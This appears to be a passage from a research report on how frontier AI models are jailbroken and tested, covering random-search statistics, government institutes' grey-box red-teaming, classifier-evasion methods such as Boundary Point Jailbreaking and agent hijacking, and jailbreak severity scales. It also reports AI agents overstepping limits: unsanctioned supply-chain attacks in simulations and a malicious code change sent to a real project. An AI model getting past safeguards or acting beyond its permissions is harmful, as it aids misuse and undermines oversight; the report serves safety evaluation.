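If about 0.3% of the combinations worked (p ≈ 0.003), a search of this size would still have a 5% chance of finding none. A shortcut for this limit is the "rule of three", which puts the highest plausible success rate at about 3/n after n attempts without a success. The Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues use for their counts, gives a slightly higher limit of about 0.4%.

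Even a 0.3% rate would mean at least 300,000 working jailbreaks among more than 100 million combinations. Someone picking at random would need about 330 attempts, on average, to find one.

The zeros are still strong evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist these attacks better than the other two models. If either had Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 1.8%, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 attempts would be less than one in 70 million.

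The 500 expert-guided attempts can't simply be added to the 1,000, because the expert didn't choose them at random. They may be the harder test. The same 500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks in each of the weaker models and none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI also used the rule of three to estimate that finding a universal jailbreak in either of the stronger models would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. This minimum depends on the size of the search as well as the strength of the models, so a longer search of the same models that still found nothing would raise it. Timm and colleagues give the same minimum for Grok 4.5 in biology, where random search also found nothing, so the test can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.5 in that domain.

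### Why government testers found what FAR.AI did not

These limits apply only to the kinds of attack that FAR.AI tried, all of which were scripted in advance. The software sent a prepared prompt, sometimes with a prepared follow-up, and never adapted to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model is expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where scripted ones tend to stop making progress.

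UK AISI's testers adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6 and had grey-box access, meaning inside information that a real attacker would lack, such as live verdicts from the classifiers. This is probably the main reason they found universal jailbreaks when FAR.AI found none. An outsider may not know which safeguard stopped a request, but testers who can see the verdicts can keep adjusting an attack until it gets past that safeguard.

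FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but UK AISI found one in April that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Adaptation may not explain the whole difference. UK AISI's jailbreak also worked when GPT-5.5 acted as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, while FAR.AI tested only chat responses. FAR.AI ran its test more than two months later, so OpenAI had time to strengthen the safeguards.

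The two results are compatible. In July 2026, someone using FAR.AI's toolkit on a small budget would probably have failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a specialist team with inside information could find one. Neither test measured how well a skilled criminal team without that information would do.

### Does a jailbroken model stay competent?

FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less competent, and detailed instructions that don't work are of little use to an attacker. Researchers call this loss of competence the "jailbreak tax", and it was large in Cunningham and colleagues' earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.

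*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much capability newer models lose when jailbroken. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty, UK and US government testers, and academic papers. They tested the jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6, using five multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge and scientific reasoning.

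For each jailbreak, researchers compared the model's accuracy with its normal score. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, since a determined attacker would also look for the wording that worked best.

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request, and a weaker model may fail to understand it. In some answers that the researchers examined closely, Opus 4.5 understood disguised requests that Haiku 4.5 did not.

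The average loss also depended on the type of question. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on memory. Longer and more elaborate jailbreaks tended to cause larger losses.

The strongest jailbreak in the study was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that UK AISI published in February 2026. It searches for text that gets a request past a classifier. The jailbreak reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2% at the longest thinking setting. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model.

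Those percentages count every exchange that Zhu and colleagues' classifier didn't block, which could include some in which the model itself refused, so they are not attack success rates. With only 25 requests, each one changes the result by four percentage points.

A real weapons or hacking project is much longer than a multiple-choice question, so small losses in accuracy can add up. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers in a row. A model that gets each one right 95% of the time will complete the project 60% of the time. If a jailbreak cuts that accuracy by 7.7%, to about 88%, the model will succeed only 27% of the time. An attacker who can spot and correct mistakes would do better.

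The evidence is mixed on whether jailbreaks reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carry out a task as an agent, and several jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. But the best attack OpenAI found against GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected its performance on long cybersecurity tasks. An attacker would choose the best jailbreak available, so OpenAI's result may be more relevant to security.

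Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to count on a jailbreak making it meaningfully less capable. Their results support that advice, at least for the most capable models. If someone gets past the safeguards, the provider should assume that the model will be nearly as useful as before.

### The newest models

GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About a fifth as many requests got past Astra's own refusals as got past Sol's. OpenAI also describes Astra as more resistant over longer tasks.

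Gray Swan tests models from different companies with the same jailbreaks and measures the chance that one attempt succeeds. Its results for three models released in November 2026 favour OpenAI:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Jailbreak attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded about four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra, and attempts involving biological weapons succeeded about twice as often. In these tests, Gray Swan counts single successful attempts, so the figures don't show how easily someone could find a universal jailbreak. Its four newest reports cover OpenAI and Google models, but not Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

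Grok's scores have risen sharply on an index from the security company F5. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.7 High has since scored 93.31, ranking third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. This is promising for xAI's newer models, but it doesn't show whether they would withstand the attacks that succeeded against Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's tests.

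A test result can also depend on which version of a model the testers receive. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, both with its full safeguards and with the biology classifiers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version refused all requests for help evading biological screening when the full safeguards were on, but rarely refused them without the classifiers. SecureBio would have missed this weakness if it had tested only the complete system. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

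Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio now regularly repeats its test of 542 biology prompts, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives results for models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5. Most scores barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

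## How do government institutes test safeguards and report what they find?

UK AISI and CAISI can examine a company's safeguards more closely than almost any other outsider. Companies give them unreleased models, details of how the safeguards work, and regular contact with the engineers who maintain those safeguards. The institutes report their findings to the company first, and the public usually gets a few paragraphs, often in the company's system card.

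The institutes test capabilities as well as safeguards. In a capability test, they measure what a model can do without safeguards restricting it. For example, UK AISI had Claude Mythos 5 attack a simulated company network, and the model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a safeguard test, they try to get that kind of help from a model whose safeguards are switched on. The two are easy to confuse in news coverage. After UK AISI published its findings on GPT-5.5 on April 30, 2026, Digital Today reported that the model had succeeded on 71.4% of the hardest hacking tasks, a figure that doesn't measure how hard its safeguards were to break.

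### From the agreement to the public summary

The fullest public account of a testing round is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It covers May to August 2025, when UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user.

The work was done under a voluntary agreement, so OpenAI could decide what to share. It gave UK AISI a lot of access, including prototypes of unreleased safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. Testers could read OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for it. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack one part at a time, and it stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

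Grey-box access like this can save testers a lot of searching. Suppose a request has to get past three safeguards, and only one of ten possible disguises works on each. An outsider who learns only that an attempt failed may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. A tester who sees which safeguards blocked each attempt can solve them separately, in at most 30 attempts. Real safeguards can't be separated this easily, because a disguise that gets past one may trigger another. Still, a criminal without this access would probably need many more hours than the institutes report.

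UK AISI's team combined red-teamers with biosecurity specialists. They looked for universal jailbreaks by hand and with automated tools, and they tested the finished product as well as individual answers. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering OpenAI's moderation. A test of the classifiers alone could have missed these faults.

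During testing, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product's engineering, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. It also used the universal jailbreaks the institute had found to measure whether its monitors were improving.

UK AISI attacked the safeguards again each time OpenAI strengthened them. By the end, the institute judged the full system substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that triggered many moderation flags. A real attacker who triggered that many would probably lose their account before finishing.

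The public summaries came last. OpenAI published its summary on September 12, 2025, when both products were already in use, and the AI Security Institute published its own a day later.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for a different kind of weakness in ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system's parts fit together, and they later attacked the released version.

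CAISI found two software vulnerabilities in an OpenAI product. At first it thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Then it combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent working for someone else. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

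Strictly speaking, this wasn't a jailbreak, because the user would have been the victim. The speed of the repair is also a poor guide to how quickly companies can fix jailbreaks. Engineers can find and change the faulty part of ordinary software, then check that the attack no longer works, but they can't be as certain that retraining a classifier has stopped a jailbreak.

CAISI and UK AISI also jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, but they measured its hacking ability, not its safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks working with the US government on the jailbreak report that had led it to withdraw Fable 5.

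### What the public can read

The institutes and companies typically publish the model's name, the kind of misuse, roughly how long the jailbreak took to develop, and whether it worked on long tasks or only on single questions. They leave out the prompts, the details of the technique and the most sensitive test questions.

Institutes and developers withhold some details mainly to avoid helping attackers, especially while similar weaknesses may still be unfixed. OpenAI describes its public chapter on GPT-5.6's safeguards as a summary of a longer internal report that contains information attackers might use. It also left its scenarios for new biological threats out of the system card, though it showed them to selected outside experts. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk test tasks for the same reason.

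UK AISI has sometimes withheld the names of models too. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it wanted to describe broad trends, not compare particular models or developers. Withholding names may make companies more willing to cooperate, but customers then can't use the results to choose a safer product.

It is easy to justify withholding the prompts, but harder to justify a summary that omits how much inside information the testers had or how long each round took, because those details wouldn't help an attacker much. Without them, a reader who learns that a jailbreak took six hours can't tell whether the safeguards were weak or the testers had unusually good access.

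UK AISI does publish some of its methods, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its automated attack of February 2026.

### UK AISI's results from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, UK AISI published its first detailed results, on five unnamed models already in public use. These included the early tests in which basic jailbreaks succeeded against every model.

By the time of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. It had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but some had become much harder to break. The main published times are:

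| Published | Model | Type of misuse | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed model | Biological | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | A few hours for single questions; about two more days for partial success on longer tasks |
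| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours |

Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, and UK AISI describes the difference as roughly fortyfold. Davies discusses the same two tests in his talk.

The fortyfold increase is evidence of progress, but it comes from only two models. UK AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both, so some of the increase could reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time. The ten-minute figure also excludes the time someone else spent discovering the public attack that the testers used, whereas the testers had to invent the seven-hour jailbreak themselves.

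Other models had improved much less. AISI reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Even within one category of misuse, a model might refuse some malicious requests and answer others without any jailbreak. The institute warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and types of misuse a tester measures.

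The institute also quantified Davies's point that more capable models aren't much harder to break. Differences in general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

UK AISI has found jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but it still argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the moment when dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get. Defenders can use that time to fix software, prepare public services and strengthen the rules. On this view, a safeguard that experts can break in seven hours is still worth having if it stops most other people.

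### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The times in the table can't show whether safeguards in general were getting better or worse. UK AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5, compared with seven hours a year or so earlier, but the GPT-5.5 test was about hacking and the earlier one was about biology, which companies defend more heavily. The institute had also changed its methods between the two tests.

Digital Watch reported that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every request in OpenAI's set, even in agentic work, so an attacker wouldn't have needed a new technique for each stage of a project.

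UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before the model's release in July 2026. After UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards and UK AISI tried again. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as developing an exploit for a software flaw, and they appeared to leave its hacking ability intact on public benchmarks.

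UK AISI's repeated successes suggest that OpenAI's repairs blocked particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness. The repairs may still have made jailbreaking harder. If the first jailbreak had taken two hours and the last had taken twelve, the safeguards would have improved considerably, even though UK AISI broke them every time. OpenAI reports only that the jailbreaks often took hours and doesn't give a figure for each round, so readers can't tell whether jailbreaking became harder.

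The testers' grey-box access gave them the classifiers' live verdicts, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitor's reasoning. An ordinary criminal without this information would have had a harder time getting past the safeguards.

### What UK AISI achieved on Claude Fable 5

Public accounts of the Fable 5 test appear to conflict. CNAS wrote that UK AISI had extended a jailbreak to agentic work within days, while Anthropic said no universal jailbreak had been found. Anthropic's system card of June 9, 2026 resolves most of the disagreement because it quotes the institute's findings directly.

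UK AISI attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to agentic work, where it sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete a whole long task, and were still modifying the attack to try to do so when Fable 5 went on sale.

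Anthropic's statement about universal jailbreaks refers to a different test, a bug bounty it ran with Gray Swan. In the public part, participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By June 5, they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. A smaller private contest used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

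The bounty participants also worked under restrictions. They couldn't connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. UK AISI's small specialist team combined manual and automated methods and had help from cybersecurity experts, so it isn't surprising that it got further than the large group of bounty participants.

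CNAS and Anthropic were therefore both right, although CNAS's description could suggest that the jailbreak worked reliably on agentic tasks. Whether UK AISI's jailbreak was universal depends partly on the definition. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal only if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and its test tasks include long projects such as developing ransomware. UK AISI's jailbreak didn't meet that standard at launch. For single questions, it may have met the more common definition of one technique that works across many prohibited requests. In its statement, the institute didn't use the word "universal" or say how many questions the jailbreak unlocked.

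Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They lasted a few hours for single questions, but were still mostly holding after more than two days for complete agentic tasks. Anthropic cares more about agentic tasks because it believes they make widespread abuse possible, and it trained its classifiers accordingly.

UK AISI asked readers not to use these times to compare Fable 5 with other models. It had little time before the release and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks that it hadn't tested this way before. The two days therefore include time spent building the test as well as breaking the safeguards.

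### Fewer results on newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months after GPT-5.6. The safeguards chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no jailbreak tests by UK AISI or CAISI. OpenAI relies on its own red-teaming, a biology test by SecureBio and the work of four private firms.

None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, an attack had to get help that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model capable enough to be useful. The result is encouraging because Astra has much stronger hacking abilities than GPT-5.6, but the firms may have had less inside information than the private firms that tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI says they could see which safeguards had blocked an attempt, but it doesn't mention access to the monitor's reasoning, which the earlier testers could read. The result also doesn't show whether Astra would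 have withstood the UK AISI team that broke GPT-5.6 in every round.

On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people install. This finding concerns what the model does without permission, not whether users can jailbreak it. As of late October, the institute's website listed no jailbreak test of Astra, though the institute may have run one privately.

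For Fable 5.1, released on September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) similarly describes safeguard tests by contractors and by Gray Swan but includes no result from either government institute. Trajectory Labs, one of the contractors, spent about 74 hours testing the model and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions, its testers obtained a working exploit, but each time a second, less capable model had supplied the critical parts.

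Private firms do useful work, but the Fable 5 tests give some reason not to treat them as a replacement for the institutes. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware past safeguards very similar to Fable 5's and failed. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days on one technique and had some success with single questions, which UK AISI had managed within hours. The comparison is rough, since the firms mostly attacked Opus 4.8 running Fable-style safeguards, but it suggests that a company that relies only on its contractors could easily underestimate what a stronger team would find.

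### Access depends on the companies' consent

The testing agreements are voluntary, so neither institute can count on seeing a model before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. A year earlier, Anthropic had said it gave government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and data from its classifiers.

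UK AISI can still examine a model after it goes on sale, but by then its findings can no longer delay the launch or change the safeguards before anyone relies on them. A company under pressure to release may also find it easier to postpone a repair than a launch.

Another weakness of voluntary testing is that companies with poor safeguards have the least reason to invite scrutiny. All the models named in the table above come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also did best in FAR.AI's tests. Public findings about the companies that did worse would be more useful to customers.

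The best argument for the voluntary system is the depth of access it has produced. A law could require a company to submit a model for testing, but it could not easily require weekly meetings, custom test versions and frank discussion between engineers. The system has also grown. In May 2026, UK AISI announced a new agreement with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. A law that set only a minimum, such as access to every major model before release, would preserve these advantages.

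Companies have a legitimate reason to be careful about what they share, because some tests require a model with lowered safeguards, which the testers then have to contain. During a 2026 cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI says its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It has since tightened the security of its tests and says more work remains. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. Such incidents justify strict conditions on access, and perhaps delays while testers improve their security. They are a weaker reason to bar the institutes from testing a model with its safeguards on.

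### Who chooses the tests and the wording?

Providers that grant access still influence the results. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for the GPT-5.5 test, and UK AISI's 2025 biology work used OpenAI's definition of misuse. If a company's policy omits a danger, a test based on that policy may miss it too.

However, if the institute uses the company's own list, the company can't dismiss a successful jailbreak as a disagreement over what is harmful, because it has already said its safeguards should block those requests. The best test would combine them with requests that the institute has chosen. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5's safeguards to UK AISI for open-ended testing "at their discretion", which comes closer to this.

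Companies also decide how prominently to present the findings in their system cards. In the opening summary of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic calls breaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The jailbreak for single questions that UK AISI developed within a few hours appears more than 60 pages later. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had complete agentic tasks in mind, and that it printed an unflattering statement in full. But someone who read only the summary would get a more reassuring picture than UK AISI gave.

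The institutes' dependence on companies' goodwill could also make them hesitate to criticise, because a company that dislikes a public finding can share less next time. UK AISI's published work shows little sign of such caution so far. The institute has reported a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it publicly criticised Astra's behaviour within a month of that model's release. Outsiders can't check whether it has kept other findings private to preserve access.

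### Who checks the repair?

A jailbreak report is most useful when someone independent confirms that the repair works. Published cases often lack that confirmation. After UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration fault prevented the institute from checking the final version. The repair may have worked, but the public had no independent evidence that it did.

OpenAI says that by the time GPT-5.6 launched, it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported. UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. Fable 5 went on sale while its test was still running. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI says it made a repair within one business day but doesn't mention CAISI repeating the attack.

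OpenAI replies that testing continues after launch, and that repeated rounds check whether earlier repairs worked. Its work with UK AISI on biology supports this, since the institute attacked successive versions and concluded that the safeguards had become much stronger. A weakness is also worth fixing even if it is found in the second month after launch.

Continued testing would reassure outsiders more if the results were easier to follow. For each reported jailbreak, a company could publish whether it had fixed the problem, whether the institute had retested it, and whether a close variation still worked, all without revealing the technique. GPT-5.5's customers, for example, would then have known whether UK AISI ever got a working version of the final safeguards to test.

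## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and who must be told?

The number of jailbreaks found in a model is a poor measure of how dangerous they are, partly because it depends on how long people search. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 from 1,000 attempts. At the same rate, 10,000 attempts would have found about 630, though the model would have been no more dangerous. Many of the jailbreaks might also be variations on one idea, which a single fix could block.

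Counting jailbreaks also gives equal weight to findings that differ greatly in severity. One jailbreak might get a model to describe an old computer virus that every antivirus program detects, while another might let anyone who pastes a paragraph into the model break into hospital networks.

Companies and governments had no shared way to express that difference in June 2026, when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to CNAS, Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak, while US officials stressed that it came from a highly credible partner. Anthropic was describing the jailbreak's scope and the officials its source, so both could be right without establishing how dangerous it was.

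The software industry rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar system because no one will ever eliminate them, so organisations have to decide which to deal with first.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after Fable 5 returned to general sale. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners were working on it too. The scale covers only hacking, so it doesn't apply to a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon.

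In the same post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples include writing ransomware and sabotaging a water supply.
- **High-risk dual use** includes developing exploits and breaking into a network to test it. Professionals and criminals do the same things here, and only the professionals have permission.
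- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing security updates and studying how existing malware works.

Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. The classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests as a safety margin. A jailbreak that only gets the model to scan public systems is therefore much less serious than one that gets it to produce ransomware, even though both bypass a block.

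The CJS scale grades a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or major help to experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 |
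| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | The score rises as the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A public technique gets full marks; one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, scores 0 |

A jailbreak has a high capability gain if its output is useful even to an expert hacker. It is easy to weaponize if the attacker needs little skill at prompting language models. The capability gain is lower if the model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which two are real, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

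The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 27 CJS-1 jailbreaks, which is another reason not to rely on counts.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that anyone could use on hundreds of questions might get a high total score even if it produced only textbook material.

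Judgment can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed weakness. The first reason covers a gap in the scoring, since a technique that finds only one flaw gets no points for breadth, however important the flaw is.

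UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 show that a jailbreak can score high on some axes and low on others. They worked on many cyber requests, so they would probably score high on breadth. They also apparently left the model's hacking ability intact, so they would probably score high on capability gain if GPT-5.6 could do more than the tools already available. But the institute reported them privately, so they would score 0 for discoverability. If someone had posted one online, its discoverability score would have risen to the maximum without any change in the model.

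That is sensible for deciding how quickly to act, since a public technique is more urgent than a secret one. But it makes the overall level less useful to a customer comparing the strength of companies' safeguards.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used Java logging tool. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

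Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of someone jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell when no other tool or model can. This jailbreak is severe because it gives the attacker a way into a huge number of servers that nobody else knows about. If someone jailbroke a present-day model into finding the same flaw, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain no new capability. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the severity differs because the other tools available to attackers have improved.

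A CJS level needs a date and a note of which tools the grader used for comparison, because it describes what the model adds to an attacker's existing abilities, and that changes as other tools improve. A CVSS base score doesn't change in this way because it describes what a flaw lets an attacker do to an unrepaired server. Log4Shell, for example, still has the maximum base score of 10 that it received in 2021.

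### Other ways to judge severity

In June 2026, CNAS proposed four axes for the US government to use, including "universality", "unlocks" and "diffusion". Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth but extends beyond hacking to jailbreaks that work across unrelated domains. Unlocks measures how dangerous the help released by the jailbreak is, with already available capabilities at the low end. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

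The remaining axis, "depth", separates jailbreaks that work for one question from those that work throughout a conversation or a long agentic task. This distinction mattered for Fable 5, whose safeguards failed much sooner for single questions than for long tasks. Anthropic's scale has no direct equivalent, but it captures some of the difference indirectly, since a model that can finish a task alone leaves the attacker with less work. A separate score for depth would make the difference easier to see.

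CNAS offers no formula for combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on each one and still disagree about the overall severity. Anthropic adds up four scores, which is more consistent, but the total can hide the reasons for a grade. Publishing the four scores beside the total would solve most of that problem.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI focused on whether a universal jailbreak worked throughout long agentic tasks. This test identifies the jailbreaks most useful to a serious attacker, but because it is pass-or-fail, it can't rank the ones that fall short. A narrow jailbreak that reveals one devastating flaw could also matter more than a universal one that speeds up routine work.

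In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, which suggests that companies are converging on what to measure, although they have yet to agree on who should measure it.

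### Who assigns the grade?

A provider has an incentive to understate the severity of its own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, so admitting that someone has found a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. In its experience, companies listen to jailbreak reports but dispute how severe the problem is and decide for themselves when to fix it.

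Anthropic's rule against lowering a level offers some protection, because a manager who dislikes a CJS-3 rating can't simply change it to CJS-2. But the rule applies only after someone has chosen the four scores, which takes judgment. If a grader decides that the output adds nothing to existing tools, the process ends at CJS-0 and the rule offers no protection.

Providers need to take part in judging severity because they have the logs and know which safeguards were active. Outsiders may also exaggerate what they have found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS project but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, a senior leader would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published statistics so that the public could see how often this happened.

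### A baseline that keeps moving

Another weakness of the capability-gain axis is that a jailbreak's grade can fall because rival models improve. Suppose a jailbreak of one company's model gives attackers a hacking skill that nothing else offers. A year later, four rivals' models have the same skill. Each of the five companies can now say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, although attackers have five places to get help instead of one.

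There is a good argument for letting the baseline move. Blocking what attackers can get elsewhere mostly hurts defenders, who need to find vulnerabilities to repair their software. Anthropic therefore allows some vulnerability finding and tries to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find.

The argument that a jailbreak is less serious when another model gives the same help is strongest when that model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it after release. The argument is much weaker when a rival's hosted model gives the help only because its safeguards are poor. FAR.AI estimated that a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $206. If graders count that help as "available", one company's weak safeguards make every other company's failures look less serious. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the least secure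 model determines how safe the whole field is. That describes the security problem accurately but would be a poor grading rule. The rival can still repair its safeguards, and a grade that assumes it won't gives every company less reason to fix its own.

Graders could reduce the problem by excluding from the comparison any help that other hosted models give only when jailbroken. They could also publish an absolute rating of the output's harmfulness alongside the capability gain. Readers would then know that a falling grade meant attackers had gained other options, not that the output had become safer.

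### Pliny's claims

The pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be the model's system prompt.

Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it had refused, but the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous requests were still working. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to generate truly dangerous material.

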